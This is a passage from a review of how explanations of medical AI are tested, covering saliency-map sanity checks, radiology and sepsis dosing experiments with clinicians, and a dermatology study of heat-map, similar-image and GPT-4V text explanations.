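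In *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, a dissertation that includes both audits, DeGrave (2024) notes that several groups had checked similar COVID-19 models with heat maps of only one to three X-rays and reported no shortcuts. Testing a model at another hospital can also miss shortcuts. For example, men were more likely to be COVID-positive in both datasets, so a model that used a patient's sex as a clue would have kept that advantage when tested on the second dataset.

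### Randomising the model

The audits confirmed what their explanations showed by altering images and measuring how the model's score changed. Most heat maps are not checked this way, so researchers have devised quicker tests of the methods that produce them.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started from the minimal requirement that an explanation of a model should change if the model does. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights, the numbers it had learned in training, with random ones, working back layer by layer from the output until nothing it had learned remained. At each stage they compared the new heat map with the original. They also trained a model on shuffled labels and compared its heat maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

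The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. The plain gradient colours each pixel by how much a small change in it would change the prediction, while Grad-CAM produces a coarser map from one of the model's last layers. Guided Backprop, which discards negative signals as it works back through the model, failed. Its maps barely changed when the weights were made random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a model, and can look convincing because the outlines are real.

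The test gave different results on medical images. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied it to eight methods on two collections of chest X-rays, one for pneumonia and one for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). This time Guided Backprop passed on both collections, and the plain gradient failed on the pneumothorax images. Another team then ran the test on X-rays of the upper limb, where the plain gradient passed and Grad-CAM failed.

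The disagreement arises partly because the teams defined a pass differently. Arun and colleagues required the randomised model's map to differ from the original at least as much as two different patients' maps usually do, which is sensible but only one possible rule. The images also affect the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that results depend on the task, and both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop passed on tasks designed to remove this effect. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a method is sound because it passed on photographs of birds, or even on another kind of X-ray.

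Passing a randomisation test shows that a saliency map depends somehow on the model's weights, but the map could still highlight the wrong features. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses randomisation as one of several checks, on two chest X-ray models of different designs.

### Overlap with radiologists' drawings

Localisation tests compare the highlighted area with the area a radiologist would outline. The usual score is intersection over union, the area that both include divided by the area that either includes. Suppose an abnormality covers 100 small squares of an X-ray, and a heat map colours 250 squares, 80 of them on the abnormality. Together they cover 100 + 250 − 80 = 270 squares, so the score is 80 / 270, or about 0.30. A map that coloured only 100 squares, again with 80 on the abnormality, would score 80 / 120, or about 0.67.

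In 2022, a Stanford-led team published the first comparison of heat maps with human performance on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding to set the standard, and three others outlined them again to show how closely people agree. Grad-CAM, the best of seven heat map methods, scored 24% lower than the second group on overlap with the standard, on average, and 76% lower on lung lesions. The model detected pacemakers, tubes and other devices very well (AUC 0.969), but the hottest point of the map fell on the device only 36% of the time. The maps overlapped with the standard better than the second group's outlines on two findings, including consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

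Coarse resolution may explain some of the shortfall. Grad-CAM's map was a 14-by-14 grid stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell was about 140 pixels wide, too coarse to trace a small nodule. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), whose tests included pneumothorax X-rays, found that larger models do not reliably help.

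Arun and colleagues averaged the areas that experts had marked in earlier patients and used this one fixed shape as the "heat map" for every new patient. On the pneumonia images, it located disease better than seven of the eight real heat-map methods. A method may therefore get a reasonable overlap score only because pneumonia tends to occur in the same parts of the chest.

Overlap tests plausibility, because it compares the map with what a radiologist expects and not with what the model did. In the previous section's example, the map that highlighted bone would score close to zero for pneumonia, although it correctly showed the model's fault. Either the model or the map may be at fault when a score is poor, and there is no way to tell which from the score alone. Developers can also raise the score directly by penalising a model in training when its map highlights anything outside the marked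 area. As the title of a 2026 paper warns, *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*.

### Repeatability and agreement

Researchers test repeatability by training the same kind of model twice from different random starting points and comparing the two heat maps for each patient. Arun and colleagues used a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. On the pneumothorax images, the eight methods scored between 0.18 and 0.64, while two networks trained to outline the collapsed lung scored 0.98. Most methods scored even lower when the two models had different designs.

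XRAI, which highlights whole regions instead of single pixels, was the most repeatable method and the best at locating disease, but it failed the randomisation test on both collections. The same flaw would make an edge detector perfectly repeatable, since its output never depends on the model.

Low repeatability is harder to interpret, because two models can reach the same prediction in different ways, and faithful explanations of them would then differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets and found that models with matching predictions often had different explanations, mainly when the models were of different types. When a vendor updates its software, accuracy might therefore stay the same while the reasons on the screen change, and a clinician who had learned to read the old reasons would have to learn to read the new ones.

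Some explanation methods can give different results for the same model and the same case. LIME makes many randomly altered copies of a case, measures how the model's predictions change, and fits a simple formula to those predictions. Because the copies are random, repeated runs can highlight different words in the same clinical note, according to *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026).

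Agreement tests apply several explanation methods to the same prediction and compare the results. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compared five methods on a language model that sorts medical abstracts. SHAP and LIME, which both work by altering the input, agreed most, with an average score of only 0.31, where 1 is complete agreement. Other pairs scored as low as 0.04.

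Low agreement between methods doesn't mean that one of them is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many of these methods calculate different quantities. One might measure the effect of a tiny change in a heart rate, and another the effect of replacing that heart rate with an average one. Both results can be correct, but a clinician who reads "most important factor" on a screen can't tell which effect the software measured. High agreement is also only weak evidence that the methods are right, since methods with similar mathematics can share a flaw.

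Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed such a disagreement to 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia. The software had correctly predicted that a patient would deteriorate, and two explanation methods each listed three main reasons for the prediction. The top reason from one method matched the vital sign that triggered the alarm, but none of the other method's reasons did. The clinicians were not very concerned, provided that the alert was accurate. That is sensible if they already know the alert is accurate, but on a ward they would read the reasons partly to judge whether it is.

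### Hiding what the explanation marks

Masking tests come closest to measuring faithfulness. Researchers hide the parts of an image that the saliency map ranks as most important, a few at a time, and track the model's score. If the map is faithful, the score should fall much faster than when they hide random parts.

Covering part of a breast scan with a grey square produces an image unlike any in the training data, so the model's score may fall because the image is strange and not because the hidden tissue mattered. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, recommends a different method for vision transformers, a newer type of image model that processes a picture as a set of patches. Researchers can exclude a patch from the model's processing completely, without a grey square, but according to the study this is not yet common in medical imaging. Many published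 faithfulness scores may therefore partly measure how models respond to damaged pictures.

### What an auditor can do that a clinician cannot

None of these tests shows whether the advice for a particular patient is right. That is acceptable in an audit, which assesses the model as a whole. If a shortcut produces an obviously odd heat map for one patient in five, someone who checks 100 maps will almost certainly notice it, but someone who checks three has a 51% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This may be how the early COVID-19 checks missed the problem. A clinician treating one patient sees only one map, which has an 80% chance of looking normal.

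When a saliency map highlights something odd, such as a letter in the corner of the image, the clinician still has a hard decision about whether to follow the model's advice, because a model that relies on the letter is sometimes right. A clinician who wrongly dismisses the advice may miss a pneumonia. An auditor can test the suspicion by swapping the letter, running the model again and comparing the result with a thousand random swaps, which wastes only an afternoon if the suspicion is wrong.

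To be useful at the bedside, a heat map would have to separate right predictions from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence does. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* sets up this comparison, which is a much more relevant test for clinicians than overlap or repeatability, but most studies have tested something easier. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heat maps and similar methods were often associated with better opinions of the system, but their effect on decisions was less clear.

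Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, go further, arguing that post-hoc explanations are useful for debugging but a poor basis for users' trust, and that experts should verify a system's predictions instead. The skin audit fits this view fairly well. Its findings would be most useful to a developer, who could add images of dark skin or correct for lighting. A clinician could use them as a plain warning about unusual lighting without seeing a counterfactual image.

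But this kind of audit requires the model itself, not just its answers. ModelDerm's developers would not release their latest version because they planned to sell it, so the team audited the 2018 version. A hospital auditing a commercial product this way would need the vendor's cooperation, weeks of computing, and about five hours of labelling from each of two dermatologists.

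## What doctors said about explanations of sepsis advice, and what they did

The demand for explanations is older than machine learning in hospitals. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections by applying several hundred if-then rules to a doctor's answers about a patient. The doctor could type WHY to see the rule that had prompted a question, or HOW to see the rules that had led to a conclusion. These explanations were faithful because they showed the rules the program actually used.

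In 1981, Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's main developer, and Randy Teach published a survey of physicians' attitudes to computer advice. The physicians rated the ability to explain advice among the most important features such a program could have. But a questionnaire cannot show whether doctors will read an explanation, or whether reading it will change what they prescribe. A research group at Imperial College London has studied both questions with doctors who treat sepsis.

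### Doses with and without an explanation

Sepsis can lower blood pressure dangerously. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Either can do serious harm in the wrong dose, but nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient, and doctors given identical information prescribe very different amounts.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors with a median of 11 years' clinical experience to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for patients from real hospital records. The advice came from the AI Clinician, a system trained on the records of 17,083 patients in Boston. It assigns each patient to one of 750 groups with similar measurements and suggests that group's dose of fluid and of noradrenaline, the most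 common vasopressor.

Each doctor prescribed for 16 patients on a computer, the first four of them for practice. The other 12 came from a pool of 24, and each doctor saw different patients in four conditions:

- The baseline condition showed only the patient's data.
- The peer condition added a chart of the doses that doctors in the Boston records had given to patients in the same group.
- The AI condition added the AI Clinician's suggested doses instead.
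- The explained condition added the suggested doses and a list of the five variables that had contributed most to placing the patient in the group.

The researchers then compared the doses that different doctors gave the same patient.

| Information added | Average difference from baseline, fluid (ml per hour) | Average difference from baseline, vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
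| Peers' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI advice | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI advice with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

The AI's advice changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation did not measurably increase that change. Doctors took 83 seconds per patient with the explanation and 79 seconds without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

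The shifts in the table are absolute differences, so a dose 50 ml above the baseline counts the same as one 50 ml below it, and ordinary disagreement between doctors contributes to every figure. The table also doesn't show that doctors trust an AI more than their peers. The peers' doses were real ones and differed from the AI's, so the two kinds of information could shift doctors' doses by different amounts even if doctors trusted both equally.

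Doctors' prescriptions varied more when the suggested dose was higher than they usually gave, presumably because some doctors followed the advice and others refused. Their prescriptions became more similar when the suggested dose was lower.

The explanation may have had so little effect partly because of how the software produced it. For each patient, the software ranked the variables by how close they were to the average for the patient's group. If a patient's heart rate and lactate almost matched the group's averages, those two would appear near the top. A doctor could see from this why the patient belonged to the group, but not why the software suggested that dose for the group. If someone had replaced the suggested dose with a dangerous one, the five variables would have stayed the same. MYCIN's HOW command, by comparison, displayed the rules that led to the recommendation.

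Some doctors commented that the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues point out that a system may be valuable because it has found patterns doctors don't see, but doctors who judge explanations by how well they fit familiar physiology will find those patterns the least convincing. The researchers also suggest that the advice alone might already have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion, leaving the explanation nothing to add.

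### Ratings that did not predict prescriptions

After the experiment, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. Doctors in training gave them an average of 2.22, and senior doctors 1.97. Both scores are poor, even though physicians say they want explanations.

Doctors who called the explanations useful ended up no closer to the explained advice than doctors who called them useless. Enthusiasm for AI and years of experience were at most trivially correlated with how close a doctor's dose was to the AI's. The largest of these correlations was −0.086, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation.

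Nagendran and colleagues concluded that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations. Their conclusion is reasonable, but their test was indirect, because closeness to the AI's dose has the same weakness as a simple agreement rate. Each doctor also saw each patient only once, so we don't know what the same doctor would have prescribed without the explanation. The result shows that the ratings didn't predict who would follow explained advice, but it doesn't show whether the explanation influenced the few doctors who liked it.

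The study also could not determine whether doctors were right to follow the advice. There was no agreed correct dose against which to count errors, and a shift of 90 ml per hour might have helped or harmed a patient.

### Safe and unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

The group's next experiment addressed two of these gaps by recording the dose each doctor chose before and after the advice, and by making some of the advice clearly dangerous. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 doctors who took part. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 of them looked. The eye-tracking glasses did not work well enough for the rest.

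The doctors worked in a mock intensive-care room with a patient mannequin, a working vital-signs monitor and a paper chart. A researcher played the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour, and then saw the advice on a 60-inch screen beside the bed. The researchers had invented the advice, which was safe for four patients and unsafe for two. In one unsafe case, the advice was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

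Four explanations appeared around the advice: a sentence on how much better the recommended action was than the alternatives, a prediction of how the dose would change the patient's risk of dying soon, the five most important variables, and the three past patients who most influenced the system. The doctors then prescribed again and said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

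The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. If requests for a senior colleague's opinion also count, the figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92%. These doctors resisted bad advice far better than the radiologists in the mammography study, but the researchers had chosen extreme doses, and a moderately bad dose would be much harder to notice. In total, the doctors would have let through about 13 unsafe recommendations and stopped about 44 safe ones. The study had no correct dose to compare against, so some of those 44 refusals may have been sensible.

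Refusing the advice did not always mean ignoring it. To measure its pull, the researchers used a standard formula from research on advice-taking:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose).

Festor and colleagues scored how far each doctor moved toward the advised dose, from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it completely. A doctor who started at 100 ml per hour, saw advice of 200 and settled on 150 would score 0.5. They found no significant difference in this score between safe and unsafe advice. On average, vasopressor doses changed more after unsafe advice (by 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice), while fluid doses changed more after safe advice (by 80 ml per hour, compared with 40 after unsafe advice). The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion, which would often have corrected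 the dose.

The researchers used eye-tracking to test whether explanations protect patients by helping doctors investigate suspicious advice. If they do, doctors should look at the explanations more when the advice is unsafe. Doctors did look at the AI screen more, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) for unsafe advice compared with 704 for safe advice, but almost all of the increase went to the recommended dose. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. The doctors also didn't look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more. They seem to have recognised the unsafe doses from their own knowledge, without needing to find out where the system had gone wrong.

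This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem. Attention to the explanations was higher on average, but the sample was too small to detect a moderate increase. A more basic problem is that each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The researchers did this to avoid adding another variable, and they acknowledge it as a limitation. A doctor who ignored the explanations therefore probably missed very little that could have helped them tell a safe dose from a dangerous one.

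Doctors' opinions again did not match their behaviour. Doctors who rated an explanation more useful did not look at it more, and this was true of all four explanations. Looking is an imperfect measure of use, though, because people may look longer at something that confuses them, and a paragraph about past patients takes longer to read than a chart.

The ratings also varied greatly between the two experiments. In the simulation, the doctors gave the explanations an average overall rating of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. That is equivalent to 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, on which the earlier ratings fall between 24 and 31. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the simulation offered more kinds of explanation and involved fewer doctors. But readers who saw only one of the two questionnaires would have reached opposite conclusions, depending on which one they saw, about whether intensive-care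 doctors find explanations of sepsis advice useful.

A more recent sepsis experiment measured how often physicians chose the optimal treatment. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical-care physicians imperfect advice on six complex decisions. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, although always following those recommendations would have produced it only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice chose it 42.9% of the time. The researchers think that weak recommendations prompted the physicians to reconsider their own assessments. If so, the distance between a doctor's dose and the advised dose is a poor measure of how useful the advice is, because doctors may benefit from a recommendation they reject.

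### The same gap in other specialties

It is hard to say when an opinion should have changed a decision about sepsis treatment, because there is no correct answer to compare the decision with. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, avoided this problem by using chest X-rays, for which advice could be judged right or wrong. They showed eight X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each came with written findings and a diagnosis, which were right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Human experts had written all of the advice, but half of the doctors believed it came from an AI system and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

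For every X-ray, the doctors rated the advice on questions such as how useful the findings were and how much they trusted the source. Radiologists rated it about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as written by an AI. Yet the label made no significant difference to their accuracy, and they followed the AI's advice just as much.

Radiologists did rate wrong advice about one point lower than right advice, and the other doctors rated it 0.4 points lower. Many of them seem to have suspected a problem but accepted the diagnosis anyway. Of the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, as did 42% of the other doctors. The written findings may have contributed, because the researchers designed them to make the wrong diagnosis plausible. Every group received findings, so the size of their effect is unknown.

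In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues found an even higher rate of agreement with bad advice. Ten specialists at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, each reviewed the cases of ten real COVID-19 patients, along with a model's prediction of whether each patient needed a hospital bed or could recover at home. They saw three explanations for each patient: SHAP values, a small decision tree that approximated the model near that patient, and a Bayesian network, which is a separate model that links variables by their probabilities.

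The specialists agreed with 86% of the predictions, but the researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. The 86% covers all ten cases, although Ud Din and colleagues, in their review of medical imaging studies, present it as the rate of agreement with wrong predictions. Even if the specialists agreed with all five correct predictions, they must also have agreed with an average of 3.6 of the five wrong ones, or 72%. Two specialists who had described themselves as sceptical of AI agreed with 90% of the predictions.

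Three features of the experiment make this figure less alarming. A prediction counted as "wrong" if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and some of those decisions may have been debatable. The specialists saw all the correct predictions first, which gave them reason to trust the model, and the later cases also seemed harder. Everyone saw explanations, so the study cannot show whether the explanations increased agreement or had no effect.

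The specialists liked SHAP best and rated it the easiest explanation to understand and the most helpful for deciding what to do. In two recorded sessions, participants spent an average of 17 seconds on it, compared with more than 30 on the decision tree. They may have preferred SHAP because it took less effort. Bergomi and colleagues also had two specialists rate the explanations for each patient, and no pair reached even moderate agreement on how understandable or helpful the explanations were. A hospital that chooses an explanation based on what a few clinicians like could therefore make a different choice if it asked a few others.

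Interviews with cancer specialists suggest how someone can value explanations but get little from them. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which physicians and pharmacists generally favoured explanations of prescribing advice. But when they used a system, they often skipped the explanations because these were too long, took too much time or contained nothing new. Others read them mainly to confirm what they already thought. The same team later found that 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations with explanations, but no better at spotting the incorrect ones.

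Clinicians can also be wrong about whether they have understood an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study that tested how well 27 ophthalmologists understood six kinds of AI output. The ophthalmologists often rated their understanding higher than their test results justified, so asking them only whether an explanation was clear would have missed their mistakes.

### Preferring explanations and choosing accuracy

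Surveys since 1981 have continued to find strong support for explanations. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste et al., 2021) cites one in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI to unexplainable AI. The question did not mention any drawback to explainable AI, so the result is little evidence of how much physicians would give up for explanations.

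Van der Veer and colleagues asked members of the public to weigh explanations against accuracy. They convened two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 people who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing the evidence. The jurors then chose between three systems. The first was less accurate than a human expert but could explain its decisions completely. The second matched a human expert and could identify which variables mattered, but not how they mattered. The third was more accurate than any expert and gave no explanation.

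| Decision | Less accurate, full explanation | Expert-level, partial explanation | Most accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a donated kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Deciding how to handle an offender | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The most accurate system was chosen by 86% of the jurors for stroke and 92% for kidney transplants, but by only about a quarter for recruitment and criminal justice. One juror compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". But rejected job applicants could use an explanation to do better next time, and the jurors worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice.

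The juries' choice does not settle what doctors need. The jurors were considering explanations for people affected by fully automated decisions, whereas a doctor using decision support has to decide whether to act on its advice. The organisers also told the jurors exactly how accurate each system was, but a doctor rarely knows how accurate a system is for a particular patient and hopes the explanation will help to show it. One juror raised this point, arguing that doctors would sometimes wrongly follow a machine that was almost always right, especially if it gave no explanation. Finally, the choice was based on the assumption that explanations make a system less accurate, but for some medical problems a simple, readable model performs as well as a complex one.

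Patients don't always choose accuracy either. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) describes a survey of dermatology patients in which explainability accounted for 26.6% of their preferences and diagnostic accuracy for 20.6%. The survey used conjoint analysis, which infers how much people value each feature from their choices between combinations of features, so it too involved trade-offs. But these percentages depend on the options offered, and accuracy will seem unimportant if it differs only slightly between systems. The juries compared a system worse than a human expert with one that was better, which is a large difference when the decision concerns a stroke.

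Doctors asked to assume that a system is accurate can sound much like the jurors. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, interviewed 23 UK clinicians about software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Most said they did not particularly need to know how future software reached its conclusions if it was highly accurate. One emergency doctor said they would rather know less on a busy shift.

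The same clinicians had a low opinion of the software that already prints a diagnosis on their ECGs. One called it "wildly inaccurate", and several said their teachers had told them to ignore it. But that was not always easy. One junior doctor described being terrified when the software diagnosed a major heart attack and the doctor could not see any sign of it on the trace.

The clinicians' lack of interest in explanations also depended on how the term was defined. The researchers defined explainability as the ability to follow every step of an algorithm, which few clinicians wanted. Yet the interviewees liked a display that coloured the parts of the trace the software had used, which is also a kind of explanation. They were apparently more interested in knowing where to look than in how the software worked. Because the interviews were only about future software, they cannot show whether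 the colours would help clinicians reject a wrong diagnosis.

### What researchers measure

If opinions and decisions can differ this much, a study of explanations should measure both. Of the 45 studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 33 measured performance (usually accuracy), 20 measured attitudes such as trust, and 18 measured actions such as agreeing with the advice. At least eight studies must therefore have measured both attitudes and performance, but only five measured all three. Unless researchers measure actions, they can't tell whether a trusted system improved accuracy by persuading doctors or by prompting them to think again.

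Studies in medical imaging more often measure both. Of the 51 that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 33 explicitly measured trust or confidence, 34 explicitly measured decisions or accuracy, and 24 are listed under both. That last count is probably too high. The review also classes 21 of the 51 as studies of clinicians' perceptions that did not measure any change in diagnosis, so at least four of those 21 must also be listed as measuring decisions or accuracy. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from wrong advice.

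The results become less favourable as the measures move from opinion to safety:

| What the studies explicitly measured | Number of studies | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in practice, mostly by clinicians' ratings | 22 | 91% |
| Understanding, mostly by clinicians' ratings | 33 | 76% |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 73% |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 68% |
| Protection from wrong advice | 6 | 33% |

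Even the 68% for decisions overstates what explanations contribute, because some studies compared explained advice with no advice. In one, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The predictions alone accounted for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points of improvement. In another, 45 emergency physicians used a model with heat maps while treating real patients, and the model did not change their diagnoses.

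Reviews that look only at trust can be misleadingly simple. Rosenbacke and colleagues found ten studies of how explanations affect clinicians' trust. Trust increased in five, did not change in three, and rose or fell depending on the explanation in two. But several of the increases were based on clinicians saying that explanations made them trust a system more, and such statements did not predict behaviour in the sepsis experiments. A rise in trust is also good only if the advice is sound. Jackson and colleagues note that in two studies explanations reduced trust when the advice was wrong, as useful explanations should.

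None of the studies in this section reports whether clinicians' ratings of an explanation predicted their errors case by case. The closest evidence is a comparison between experts, in a study mentioned by Jackson and colleagues, where those who found the explanations useful performed worse. Those experts may have trusted persuasive explanations too much, or they may have been weaker diagnosticians who needed more help. To tell which, researchers would have to check whether the same doctor made more mistakes on the cases where the explanation seemed most convincing.

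The data for a first attempt already exist. Bergomi and colleagues collected ratings and decisions for every patient. Gaube and colleagues did the same for every X-ray in the 2021 experiment, and their data are public. Anyone using the X-ray data would have to leave out the question about how much the doctor agreed with the findings, since doctors who agree with wrong findings will tend to give the wrong diagnosis. The question about how useful the findings were would be a fairer test.

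## Four kinds of explanation in skin diagnosis, for doctors and lay people

Most of the experiments so far tested one or two kinds of explanation on one kind of user, and some never showed users wrong advice. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four displays, including a written explanation, among members of the public, medical students and primary care physicians. The advice was sometimes wrong, so the results can be used directly in the break-even formula. The study appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

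### How the experiment worked

The 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed a melanoma or a nevus (an ordinary mole). They began with a short tutorial on the warning signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry and irregular borders. A model also gave a diagnosis for every photograph. The researchers chose the images so that the model was right on 10 of the 12 (83%), close to its 85% accuracy in testing.

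The 153 physicians and 320 medical students had a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, with an auto-complete list of 445 skin diseases. Most of the photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, pityriasis rosea (a harmless rash) or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a rare cancer). The model was right on about 79% of the images.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays:

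- Prediction alone gave the model's diagnosis and its confidence.
- The heat map display added a Grad-CAM overlay.
- The similar-images display added three photographs from the training data that had the same diagnosis as the prediction.
- The text display added a few bullet points written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images.

The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the other model's diagnosis, whether right or wrong, and told it to give reasons for that diagnosis, list only signs it was certain of and add nothing else. GPT-4V had no access to the other model's workings, so its explanation could match how that model reached its diagnosis only by coincidence. The instructions also did not allow it to mention evidence against the diagnosis.

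Some participants judged each image on their own before they saw the advice. Others saw the advice first and then answered again with it hidden. The gains and losses below are for the first group, because only that group has an unaided score to compare with.

### Larger gains and larger losses for lay people

Lay people were right 69.7% of the time without the AI and 75.8% with it. The table gives the change in percentage points for each display.

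| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding a text explanation made the gain about 1.6 times as large and the loss about 1.4 times as large. Text explanations therefore seem to have made people follow the AI more often without making them much better at choosing when to follow it.

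A rough conversion into the reliance measures shows the same pattern. If people's unaided accuracy was about 70% whether or not the AI was right, and they changed their answers only towards the advice, then RAIR was about 28% with prediction alone and 44% with text, while RSR was about 79% and 70%. The real RSR figures may be lower, because images the AI misclassified were probably harder for people too.

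The evidence that text explanations make people follow the AI more is stronger than the evidence on how much they help or harm. Each person saw only two wrong predictions. Text explanations did not differ significantly from the prediction alone, either when the AI was right (p = 0.18) or when it was wrong (p = 0.11). Only the increase in the gap between these two cases, about 11 points, was significant (p = 0.03).

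Almost all of the overall improvement came from harmless moles. Accuracy rose by 11 points on these but by only half a point on melanomas, and that half-point rise could easily be chance. The AI mostly corrected people's false alarms and did not help them find more cancers.

### When text is worth showing

Against prediction alone, text added 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points when it was wrong. The break-even point is therefore

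6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) = 0.575.

Text explanations raise lay people's average accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. In the experiment it was right 83.3% of the time, so text should have added 0.833 × 4.8 − 0.167 × 6.5 = 2.9 points, matching the difference between the overall gains of 7.7 and 4.8. The same calculation gives break-even points of about 44% for heat maps and 51% for similar images, but the differences behind those figures are even smaller and less certain.

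Random guessing on a question with two answers is right half the time, so almost any model worth using would be more than 58% accurate. By this measure, text was the best of the four displays for the public, which is odd given that Xu and colleagues call it a double-edged sword.

But the formula counts a missed melanoma the same as an unnecessary appointment. At 83.3%, text is no longer worthwhile if an error it causes matters more than 3.7 times as much as one it corrects.

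The mix of images also matters, because half of those in the experiment's pool were melanomas. Suppose instead that 10 of every 1,000 moles people photograph are melanomas, and that the model is right on 85% of melanomas and 85% of harmless moles. It would then call about 157 moles melanomas, and only 5% of those verdicts would be correct. Its "harmless" verdicts would be correct 99.8% of the time. If text were as persuasive as it was in the experiment, it would lower people's accuracy on the "melanoma" verdicts and raise it on the "harmless" ones. The one or two melanomas the model called harmless would be the most dangerous errors. A developer would have to decide separately whether to show text with each kind of verdict, and average accuracy would be a poor guide.

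### True reasons for a wrong diagnosis

Three dermatologists rated how correct and how informative each explanation was. Text explanations helped lay people even when these ratings were low. Among poorly rated explanations of correct predictions, text improved lay people's accuracy by about 9 points more than similar images and about 11 points more than heat maps. A poor explanation does no harm when the prediction is correct, but this result suggests that the quality of the explanations had little to do with their effect.

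When the AI was wrong, GPT-4V had rarely invented anything. In one case the AI diagnosed melanoma in an atypical but harmless mole, and the explanation included the line "The shape of one half does not match the other half". This was roughly true of the photograph, but a lay person doesn't know how many harmless moles are also asymmetrical. Checking each statement for accuracy, which is how people usually test language models for errors, would not have revealed the mistake.

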